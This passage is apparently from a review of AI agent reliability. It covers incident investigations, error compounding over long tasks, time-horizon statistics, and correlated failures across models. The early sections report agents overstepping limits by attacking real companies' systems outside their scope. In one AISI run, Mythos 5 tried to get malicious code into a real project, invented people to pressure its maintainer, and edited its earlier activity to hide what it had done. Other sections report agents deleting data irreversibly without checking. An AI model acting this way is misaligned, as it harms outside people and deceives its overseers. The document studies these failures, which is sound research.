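If the false belief had been driving the attack, weakening it should have made the attack rarer. That happened only when the evidence was unambiguous. When told outright that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one. Perhaps it continued as long as there was any chance that the world was fake, or perhaps the simulation story was mostly a justification for something it was going to do anyway. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested doubts that it hadn't written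 down, but Anthropic considers these inconclusive and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

The research model came closer to making an honest mistake. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) testing whether its internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it wasn't. But its reading of the evidence was slanted. It took 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy that saw the same items one at a time put the figure at 66%. The model stopped once it recognized a real company's name, but that may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

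The early version of Opus 4.6 first blundered by giving its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which cut off the target and made the exercise impossible. The model recognized this and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work because of another configuration error. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it looked for the hidden text elsewhere and ended up in a stranger's machine.

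This suggests that some of what looks like stubbornness comes from having no way to end the task. Anthropic tested the idea on the research model, whose target had shut down partway through the task. When the instructions offered a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down.

All of this evidence has weaknesses. The replays used simulated responses and started from transcripts in which the model was already misbehaving, and Anthropic relied on AI graders to classify the results. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, although it arranged for METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate as well. The comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

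### Failing to check

Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company. It called the company's website real in its written reasoning, and when Anthropic interrupted replays to ask, it said the company was real 89% of the time. But it wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because the site was reachable from the exercise and had nearly the right name.

The model almost never examined this assumption. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model raised the question of ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of the reruns. When asked directly whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. But when Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

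The model could work out the answer, and it acted differently when told the answer directly. It engaged with the real site in about 69% of unaltered replays. When Anthropic added a notice to the site stating that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Adding evidence that the company was real made no difference, as one would expect, since the model already thought it was.

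A missing check explains this case better than indifference to permission does. The explanation is still uncomfortable, because few users would think to tell an agent not to break into a company they have never heard of.

Checking doesn't always prevent harm, though. The research model checked a great deal and still attacked real systems, because it interpreted the results in favor of continuing. Checks protect people only if the agent would accept results that count against what it wants to do.

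### Losing an instruction

An instruction can stop working in two ways. The software may drop it when condensing a long session, as in some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Or the instruction may stay in the context but lose its influence over what the agent does next.

Anthropic measured the second effect by replaying the Mythos 5 run from points close to its harmful actions, with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. It never stopped without a reminder.

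Three turns is a very small part of a run of nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction that contradicts it. Nobody had given Claude any limits on scope in the four incidents, so they don't show an agent losing track of an instruction. But the experiment suggests that a rule given at the start of a long session may have much less effect by the time it matters. The model in the test was already deep into a harmful plan, so the drop may be less steep in ordinary work.

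Condensing the context can also change what an agent appears to believe. At many points in the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility as much as 88% of the time. The rate later fell to nearly zero, then jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the context for the second time, even though the facts about the internet had not changed.

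### When the internet access was intentional

A case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is harder to call a mistake. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools for a capture-the-flag exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of its 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, and the only other run with such actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

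In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. By contrast, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in its own four incidents.

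AISI made some errors. A faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the rules, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But AISI notes that Mythos 5 also did this in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

Mythos 5 could still have been acting on a false belief, since it had referred to the people it targeted as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the summary the model was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked the model directly about the situation.

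With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

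The justifications were often poor. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Across the models Järviniemi and colleagues examined, only 11–57% of runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

Overreach describes these results better than blunder, because the model had the relevant facts and could draw the right conclusion from them. The results also make the contrast with Anthropic's incidents less clear. Claude's operators had given it a false premise in those incidents, and AISI had not, but Mythos 5 explained away the evidence in both cases. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test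 this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

### Telling the causes apart

One proposal separates these causes by what happened to the information that should have prevented the harm. The agent may have had the information early on, but it no longer affected the agent's choice. The agent may never have had the information because it failed to check, even though one command or one question to the user would have supplied it. Or the agent may have taken the information into account and misjudged what mattered.

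To test for lost threads, researchers would collect failures and rerun them with the relevant information put back just before the harmful step. If the agent then behaves well, it had lost the thread. To test for missing checks, they would give the agent a tool or a prompt for gathering more information before a risky action, and see whether the agent uses it and then avoids the harm. Failures that neither change prevents would count as misjudged values. The proposal predicts that lost threads are the most common, especially in long runs, and that misjudged values are rare.

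No published study appears to have run both tests on the same set of failures. Anthropic's replays come closest, and they show that the first test cannot distinguish restoring a forgotten instruction from supplying a new one. A reminder about scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays, so the test would classify its behavior as a lost thread. But the original instructions contained no such limit for the model to forget.

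The second test has a similar weakness. Opus 4.7 conceded that it lacked permission as soon as Anthropic asked who had granted it, which suggests that it had not checked beforehand. But a model might also back down only because a pointed question implies that something is wrong.

The AISI experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the prediction that misjudged values are rare. The information was in the summary and the model could state what it implied, but the attacks continued. However, the agent's job in these exercises was to attack something, so they are weak evidence about why an agent deletes the wrong folder while tidying up.

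For ordinary deletions, the missing check seems the more promising explanation. In the $HOME accidents, a reminder not to delete the user's files probably wouldn't have helped much, because the agent apparently thought it was deleting a temporary folder. Checking the folder's full path or contents first would have exposed the error. Testing this explanation properly would require replaying many such accidents from complete logs, with and without the check, but users' public complaints seldom include such detailed records.

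## How do errors build up over a long task?

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes a t-step task with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how long a task an agent can finish at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives the horizon H, in steps:

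H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | about 693 steps | about 10 steps |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 steps | about 100 steps |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600 steps to the horizon, while the same gain from 90% to 90.9% adds less than one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slow even when the length of task a model can finish is growing fast.

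The 99% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon at every level of accuracy. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes a 693-step job in half of its attempts, but a user who needs 99 successes in 100 can give it only jobs of about 10 steps or fewer.

In a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", the computer scientist Yann LeCun made a well-known version of this argument about models that generate text one token at a time. It assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of error and that the model never corrects itself, so any single error is fatal. Real agents violate both assumptions. The formula is too pessimistic for a coding agent that can fix its code after seeing a failing test, but it is too optimistic if an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

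### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed how one error can lead to more in programs that learn by copying an expert. For example, a program might learn to drive from recordings of a good driver. In situations like the recorded ones, it errs with a small probability ε at each step. But once it drifts to the edge of the road, where a good driver seldom goes, the recordings offer little guidance. In the worst case, it gets every later step wrong too.

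Ross and Bagnell proved that the extra loss from such mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of remaining steps it can affect. If the program can get back to familiar situations within a few steps, the loss grows only about linearly with T.

If a program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one, it takes about 5 wrong steps on average in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If each mistake instead lasts three steps, the averages are about 0.3 and 0.6.

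Language models first learn to continue text that people wrote, so they face a similar gap between training and use when their context fills up with their own mistakes. Later training by trial and error lets them practice recovering. The T²ε result is a worst case, and experiments are needed to tell whether a given agent comes close to it.

Sinha and colleagues used a simple experiment to isolate the effect. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary stayed in the context, so the model didn't have to remember facts or make a plan.

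When answering directly, without writing out any reasoning first, all but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models stayed nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Their errors came from keeping track of a total while doing both.

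The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so carrying an old error forward couldn't lower the score for later turns. The score still fell, which means the models made new mistakes more often as the task went on.

Two likely explanations were that models get worse as their context gets longer, whatever it contains, and that they get worse because it contains their own errors. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

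Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

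The effect disappeared in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before each answer. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did equally well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task, may weaken its tendency to continue patterns. The test software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to old answers. Asking a model to check its earlier work didn't reliably help, but showing it only its most recent turns did.

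The paper's ranking of leading models is now out of date. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could add up 432.

The result with reasoning models is encouraging for agents but covers only part of the problem. A model can ignore a wrong total in its context and do the next addition correctly. But if an agent has written the wrong database name into a settings file, ignoring its earlier messages won't fix the error, because later commands will read the file. Many tasks also require the agent to use its history, unlike a task where each turn supplies a new word.

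Sinha and colleagues looked for similar behavior in more realistic tests, using other researchers' notes on failed runs. They estimate that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). This evidence is much less conclusive, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its earlier errors or may not have found a better approach.

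### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, since one agent may take 20 steps to do something that another does in five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses human working time instead. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is expected to complete with 50% probability. The agent is usually several times faster than the people, so a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean it works for 10 hours.

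Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analyzed METR's early results using survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is the same for every minute the task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom's chance of decaying stays constant. Under this model, the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life.

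On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise.

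The proposal is again p^t, with t measured in minutes instead of steps. Ord took the good fit as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People doing METR's tasks, however, did not follow the same curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change over time. With T as the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

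0.5^((t/T)^k)

The number k determines how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1, as in a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but their k was no closer to the human value.

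In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord conceded on February 4, 2026 that the hazard probably isn't constant. Ord was persuaded because the new curve's extra adjustable number, k, came out significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have settled the matter, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Ord puts the typical value of k for AI agents at about 0.6.

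The table works this out for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | about 9 minutes | about half a minute |
| 90% horizon | about 1.5 hours | about 26 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 3.2 hours | about 1.5 hours |
| Success on a 40-hour task | about 6% | about 20% |
| Success on a 100-hour task | about 0.1% | about 6% |

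Compared with Ord's first model, a falling hazard makes the agent look more capable on very long tasks (bottom rows) but much less dependable on short tasks that have to go right (top row).

The half-minute figure is an extrapolation, and the Weibull curve may be wrong for very short tasks. With the human value of 0.37 and the same 10-hour horizon, the formula gives a person a 99% horizon of about 0.4 seconds, which is hard to take literally. METR fits a different curve, the log-logistic, which describes the data about as well. Hamilton found that each curve fit seven models better than the other did. According to Ord, the log-logistic curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does, or around 10 minutes for this agent.

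METR's data record only whether an agent passed each task, not when in a run it failed. The "time" on the curve comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer ones. A falling hazard therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes more careful as it works.

Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent's chance of success halves with every extra hour of task length on the hard ones and every extra 10 hours on the easy ones. Average success drops by 28% over the first hour, but by only about 7% between 10 hours and 11, because almost all the successes at that length come from easy tasks. The average hazard falls even though the hazard for each kind of task stays constant.

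METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that such differences between tasks are large. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether it succeeds on one of these tasks therefore often depends on whether it is able to do that task, rather than on chance.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AIs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

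METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on reliably. A few broken tasks or a different choice of method could also change the estimated horizon a great deal. METR's suite had about 230 tasks in early 2026, while Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at a failure rate of 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

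A METR experiment shows how much the rare failures matter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. When METR replaced all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the estimated 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Although the altered results were strictly better, the estimated 50% horizon fell to 9 hours because the fitted curve could now drop more steeply. Users who depend on the agent would least expect failures on easy tasks, and these failures are too few to measure well.

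In 2025, METR found that these horizons had been doubling about every seven months. By May 2026, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few long tasks. On November 20, 2026, METR published new results from a suite with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

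Progress is less even on work that a computer can't check. In one of the new tests, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding whether a folder is safe to delete also takes some judgment, so a work-week horizon on programming tasks is a poor guide to how often an agent will decide correctly.

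*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability over such tasks. Until one can, a claim that an agent is 99% reliable at a given task length needs direct testing at that length.

### What happens after the first mistake?

A pass-or-fail result can't show whether an agent made one fatal mistake or several that it partly fixed. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs step by step. All but 102 came from TerminalBench, where agents work at a computer's command line, or SWE-bench, where they fix problems in real software projects. The rest involved biological data analysis. The command-line and software runs used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

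Annotators marked a step as an error if it changed something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first error in every run and agreed fairly well on where it was.

In the failed runs that the researchers selected for their benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 14 on SWE-bench and step 7 on TerminalBench. The median run lasted 23 or 24 steps. Agents on TerminalBench therefore typically went wrong with most of the run remaining, though the position of the first mistake varied widely.

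In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time when the previous step was correct and 40.4% of the time when it was wrong. In command-line work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Independent errors would be equally likely after a correct or a wrong step, so these rates are strong evidence against the simple p^t formula.

Clustering is weaker evidence that one error causes the next. Hard tasks and weak models produce more errors throughout a run, so pooling those runs with easier ones can make errors look clustered even if none causes another. Sinha's experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose which errors to plant in the history. Rahman and colleagues provide some more direct evidence that errors cause later ones. They had an AI judge sort mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones, and the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of failed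 runs to 39% in the last third.

The clustering is also less extreme than in Ross and Bagnell's worst case. If the chance of an error depended only on the step before, a streak of wrong steps would last 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in command-line work. Errors would come in bursts, but their total number would grow about linearly with the length of the run. Under the same assumption, about 5% of all steps would be wrong in software engineering and 11% in command-line work, close to the 4.3% and 10.9% that annotators labeled wrong in the runs used for training.

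An agent can take correct steps after a mistake without recovering from it. For example, it may edit the wrong file and then test that edit sensibly. Of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, 69.5% never solved the task. In more than four-fifths of the failed software and command-line runs, the final step looked correct on its own, so a person who checked only the end of the log would have seen nothing wrong.

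Whether an agent recovered from a mistake depended heavily on its environment. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of the runs that contained one, but they still solved the task in 72% of those runs because failing tests and error messages showed them what to fix. Command-line agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task in only 19% of their runs with a mistake. Within each environment, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to the chance of success. Rahman and colleagues call these findings directional because the samples are smaller than those behind their main results.

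This suggests that the "no self-correction" assumption is badly wrong for errors in code, which tests catch, but roughly right for errors such as deleting a folder the code never needed, which tests usually miss.

About 43% of the failed runs had no identifiable first mistake. In these runs, the failure built up through several weak decisions, none of them clearly wrong when the agent made it. Such failures can't be traced to one error that spread through the run, or to one moment when somebody should have stepped in.

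In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied task length directly by adding necessary steps to existing tasks or joining several tasks together. This separates the length a task requires from the time an agent wastes on it. Across more than 3,100 runs, poor planning and lost information came to dominate the failures as tasks got longer. In one example, an agent migrating a database deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data.

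Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, put only 1.2% of mistakes in their memory category. The two studies define their categories differently. Wang and colleagues also let one failure count under several headings, while Rahman and colleagues assigned each mistake to one. If an agent forgets a rule and then types a forbidden command, that could be a memory failure in one study and an action failure in the other. Wang and colleagues' approach is probably better for spotting lost instructions, while Rahman and colleagues' is better for counting mistakes.

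### Failing is different from doing harm

Time horizons don't measure harm, because METR scores only whether the agent completed the task. An agent can complete its task and still destroy something else, as Claude Code did when it tidied the folder.

Suppose each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing irreversible harm. A 1,000-step run then has a chance of 1 − 0.99999^1000, or about 1%, of causing such harm at least once, and a million runs would cause about 10,000 harms. Yet an agent with the same chance of failing at each step would have a 50% horizon of more than 69,000 steps and would score very well on any existing test.

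The "no self-correction" assumption is often wrong for ordinary errors, but it holds by definition for irreversible ones. An agent can rewrite bad code, but it can't recover permanently deleted data. It may notice the loss and still finish the task, which improves its success rate without reducing the harm.

The total number of harms depends on the average rate per step and the number of steps, even if the rate varies during a run. If an agent causes harm once every 100,000 steps on average, a billion steps will produce about 10,000 harms, whether they are spread evenly or concentrated in a few disastrous runs. The total is also the same whether people use those steps for a million long runs or 100 million short ones. Long tasks add harm to the extent that they lead people to use more steps overall, or that an agent becomes more dangerous per step late in a run.

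The average can vary widely with conditions. In the Cornell tests, ordinary faults raised the rate of harmful steps more than a hundredfold, so a rate measured without faults may not apply to work where they occur. Errors also become less consistent between attempts as runs get longer, according to Anthropic's follow-up to the hot mess study, so a few error-free trial runs are limited evidence that later runs will go well.

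Showing that an agent's harm rate per step is low takes a lot of evidence. If an agent completes n independent steps with no harm, one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 harmless steps. An agent that causes one harm on average in a million runs of 1,000 steps has a rate of 1 in a billion, and confirming a rate that low would take about 3 billion harmless steps.

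Rahman and colleagues produced one of the few counts of harm within complete runs. They used a keyword search to find possible unsafe actions, then had an AI judge examine each one in context, including those in runs that had solved the task. The judge found 65 unsafe actions, among them 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. None of the 65 was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

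In one run, an agent building a project got the message "No space left on device". To free space, it deleted the largest directory it could find without checking what was in it. The directory held the only copy of a long experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. The deletion fixed the space problem, and the run still counted as solved.

The runs contained about 75,000 steps, so the judge counted roughly one irreversible unsafe action per 1,500 steps. That is more than 60 times the rate in the example above. It would be wrong to apply this rate directly to today's agents, because it comes mostly from 2025 models on test machines. It also depends on the judge, since one AI judge found an irreversible, destructive action in 3 of the solved runs and another found one in 14. The keyword search may have missed other cases.

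Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the context was filling up and the agent cleared files or freed resources to keep going. That would make long runs more dangerous per step, even if the chance of failing at each step declines. But the paper doesn't give the number of unsafe actions per step at each stage, so we can't tell from it how much the danger rises. Some late deletions may have happened because the disk was filling up, which takes time whatever the agent's state.

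Finding the mistakes afterwards is also hard. The best of six leading models identified the exact first mistake in only 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed command-line runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Scout, which did better. They then used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On the newer Terminal-Bench 2.0, a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81.8% of the time, and choosing with Scout raised the success rate to 90.2%. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%.

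Scout picked the run most likely to be right. It didn't repair a failing run or stop one in progress, though the researchers suggest that a model like it could do so. The Terminal-Bench comparison used five attempts per task. If an agent made those attempts one after another on a live system, choosing the best result would raise the success rate, but the user would still have the side effects of all five, including any harmful ones.

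## When do many agents make the same mistake?

Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent that has a 0.1% chance of destroying important data on any given day. If the agents fail independently, they cause one loss a day on average. About 37% of days have no losses, and a day with ten or more comes about once in 25,000 years. Now suppose the agents share a flaw that makes them all fail on one day in a thousand. The average is still one loss a day, but 999 days out of 1,000 have no losses, and on the remaining day every company loses its data.

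When many agents make the same mistake on the same day, engineers would call it a common-cause failure. It doesn't add to the long-run total of losses, but it can make each loss harder to repair. A hosting company that can restore one customer's database in an evening might need weeks to restore a thousand.

A shared flaw is also harder to discover in advance. In this example, there is a 69% chance that a year passes without a loss. If 1,000 agents fail independently, a year without losses provides 365,000 harmless days of operation, which is strong evidence that the daily failure rate is below 0.001%. If they always fail together, the same year provides only 365 independent observations, enough to conclude only that the rate is below about 0.8%.

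Agents can come to fail together in three ways:

| Route | Example | Where researchers have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Every copy mistakes the same kind of file for junk | Joint errors mostly in question answering. Studies of acting agents compare kinds of mistakes |
| Same trigger | An update changes the format of a tool's replies | In acting agents, but with faults that researchers added on purpose |
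| Error passed on | A planning agent sends a wrong database name to ten others | In acting agents, within single teams |

### How many independent agents is a group worth?

The error correlation ρ measures how far two agents fail on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they fail on exactly the same ones. When N agents have the same error rate and every pair has the same ρ, the effective number of independent agents is

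N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where you learn less from interviewing ten members of one family than ten strangers. Averaging N independent estimates cuts the error variance to 1/N of a single estimate's. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the errors only partly cancel, and the variance falls to (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N of a single estimate's. The effective number is the number of independent estimates that would give the same variance.

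| Error correlation | 10 agents are worth | 1,000 agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

However many agents there are, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the error correlation, ρ, between copies of small language models choosing between a true and a false answer. Across four model families, ρ averaged 0.68 for copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

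The researchers also had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B trade in a simulated prediction market, where each could see the current price before betting. The market was right 67.6% of the time, while a copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so the group did no better than a single copy. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether it had 5 agents or 40.

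The questions had known answers, so the study tested factual knowledge rather than real forecasting. They came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which models may all have picked up from the same sources. The correlation could be lower on other questions.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favor the kind of answer raters prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this training raised ρ from 0.47 to 0.75, but it also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%. Those figures imply that two copies would both be wrong on about 18% of questions after the training, compared with 20% before it. A higher correlation therefore doesn't always mean more joint failures, because each copy may also make fewer errors.

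The effective number measures how well errors cancel when somebody averages or votes, not how many companies lose data on the same day. If two agents each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With a daily failure rate of 0.1%, a ρ of 0.01 makes any two agents 11 times as likely to fail on the same day as they would be if their failures were independent.

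In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They showed that the algorithm can be the best choice for each decision-maker individually and still leave the group worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why models trained on the same data make the same error. The data may contain no example of some rare case, so retraining on the same data won't help. Or the training procedure may have made an unlucky random choice, and another run will often avoid the error.

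A similar distinction applies to copies of a finished model. If an agent deletes a folder because of an unlucky random choice of words, most other copies would probably have left the folder alone. But if training taught the model that folders with such names are disposable, most copies would delete it. Sohl-Dickstein calls the first kind of error variance and the second bias. A hot mess, whose errors are mostly variance, is therefore less likely to cause 1,000 identical losses in one day than a model that is consistently wrong about something.

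### Do different models fail separately?

A company might use models from several developers in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

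| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement when both were wrong | Expected if they picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. So as models improve, switching developers may protect less against the errors that remain.

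The comparison with random picking exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than chance. When the answer key is wrong, accurate models are also marked wrong together for giving the right answer, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's counted errors.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés, then simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of this agreement may not be error, because the employers were all assumed to be filling the same job, and some applicants may have been unsuited to it.

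Correlations are even higher in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. At the average of 0.77, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models answered them correctly and with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, so obvious leaks don't explain the result.

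The way Spiro measures error is a bigger concern. The error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though they shared no particular mistake. The high correlations therefore partly reflect that all three models were often uncertain.

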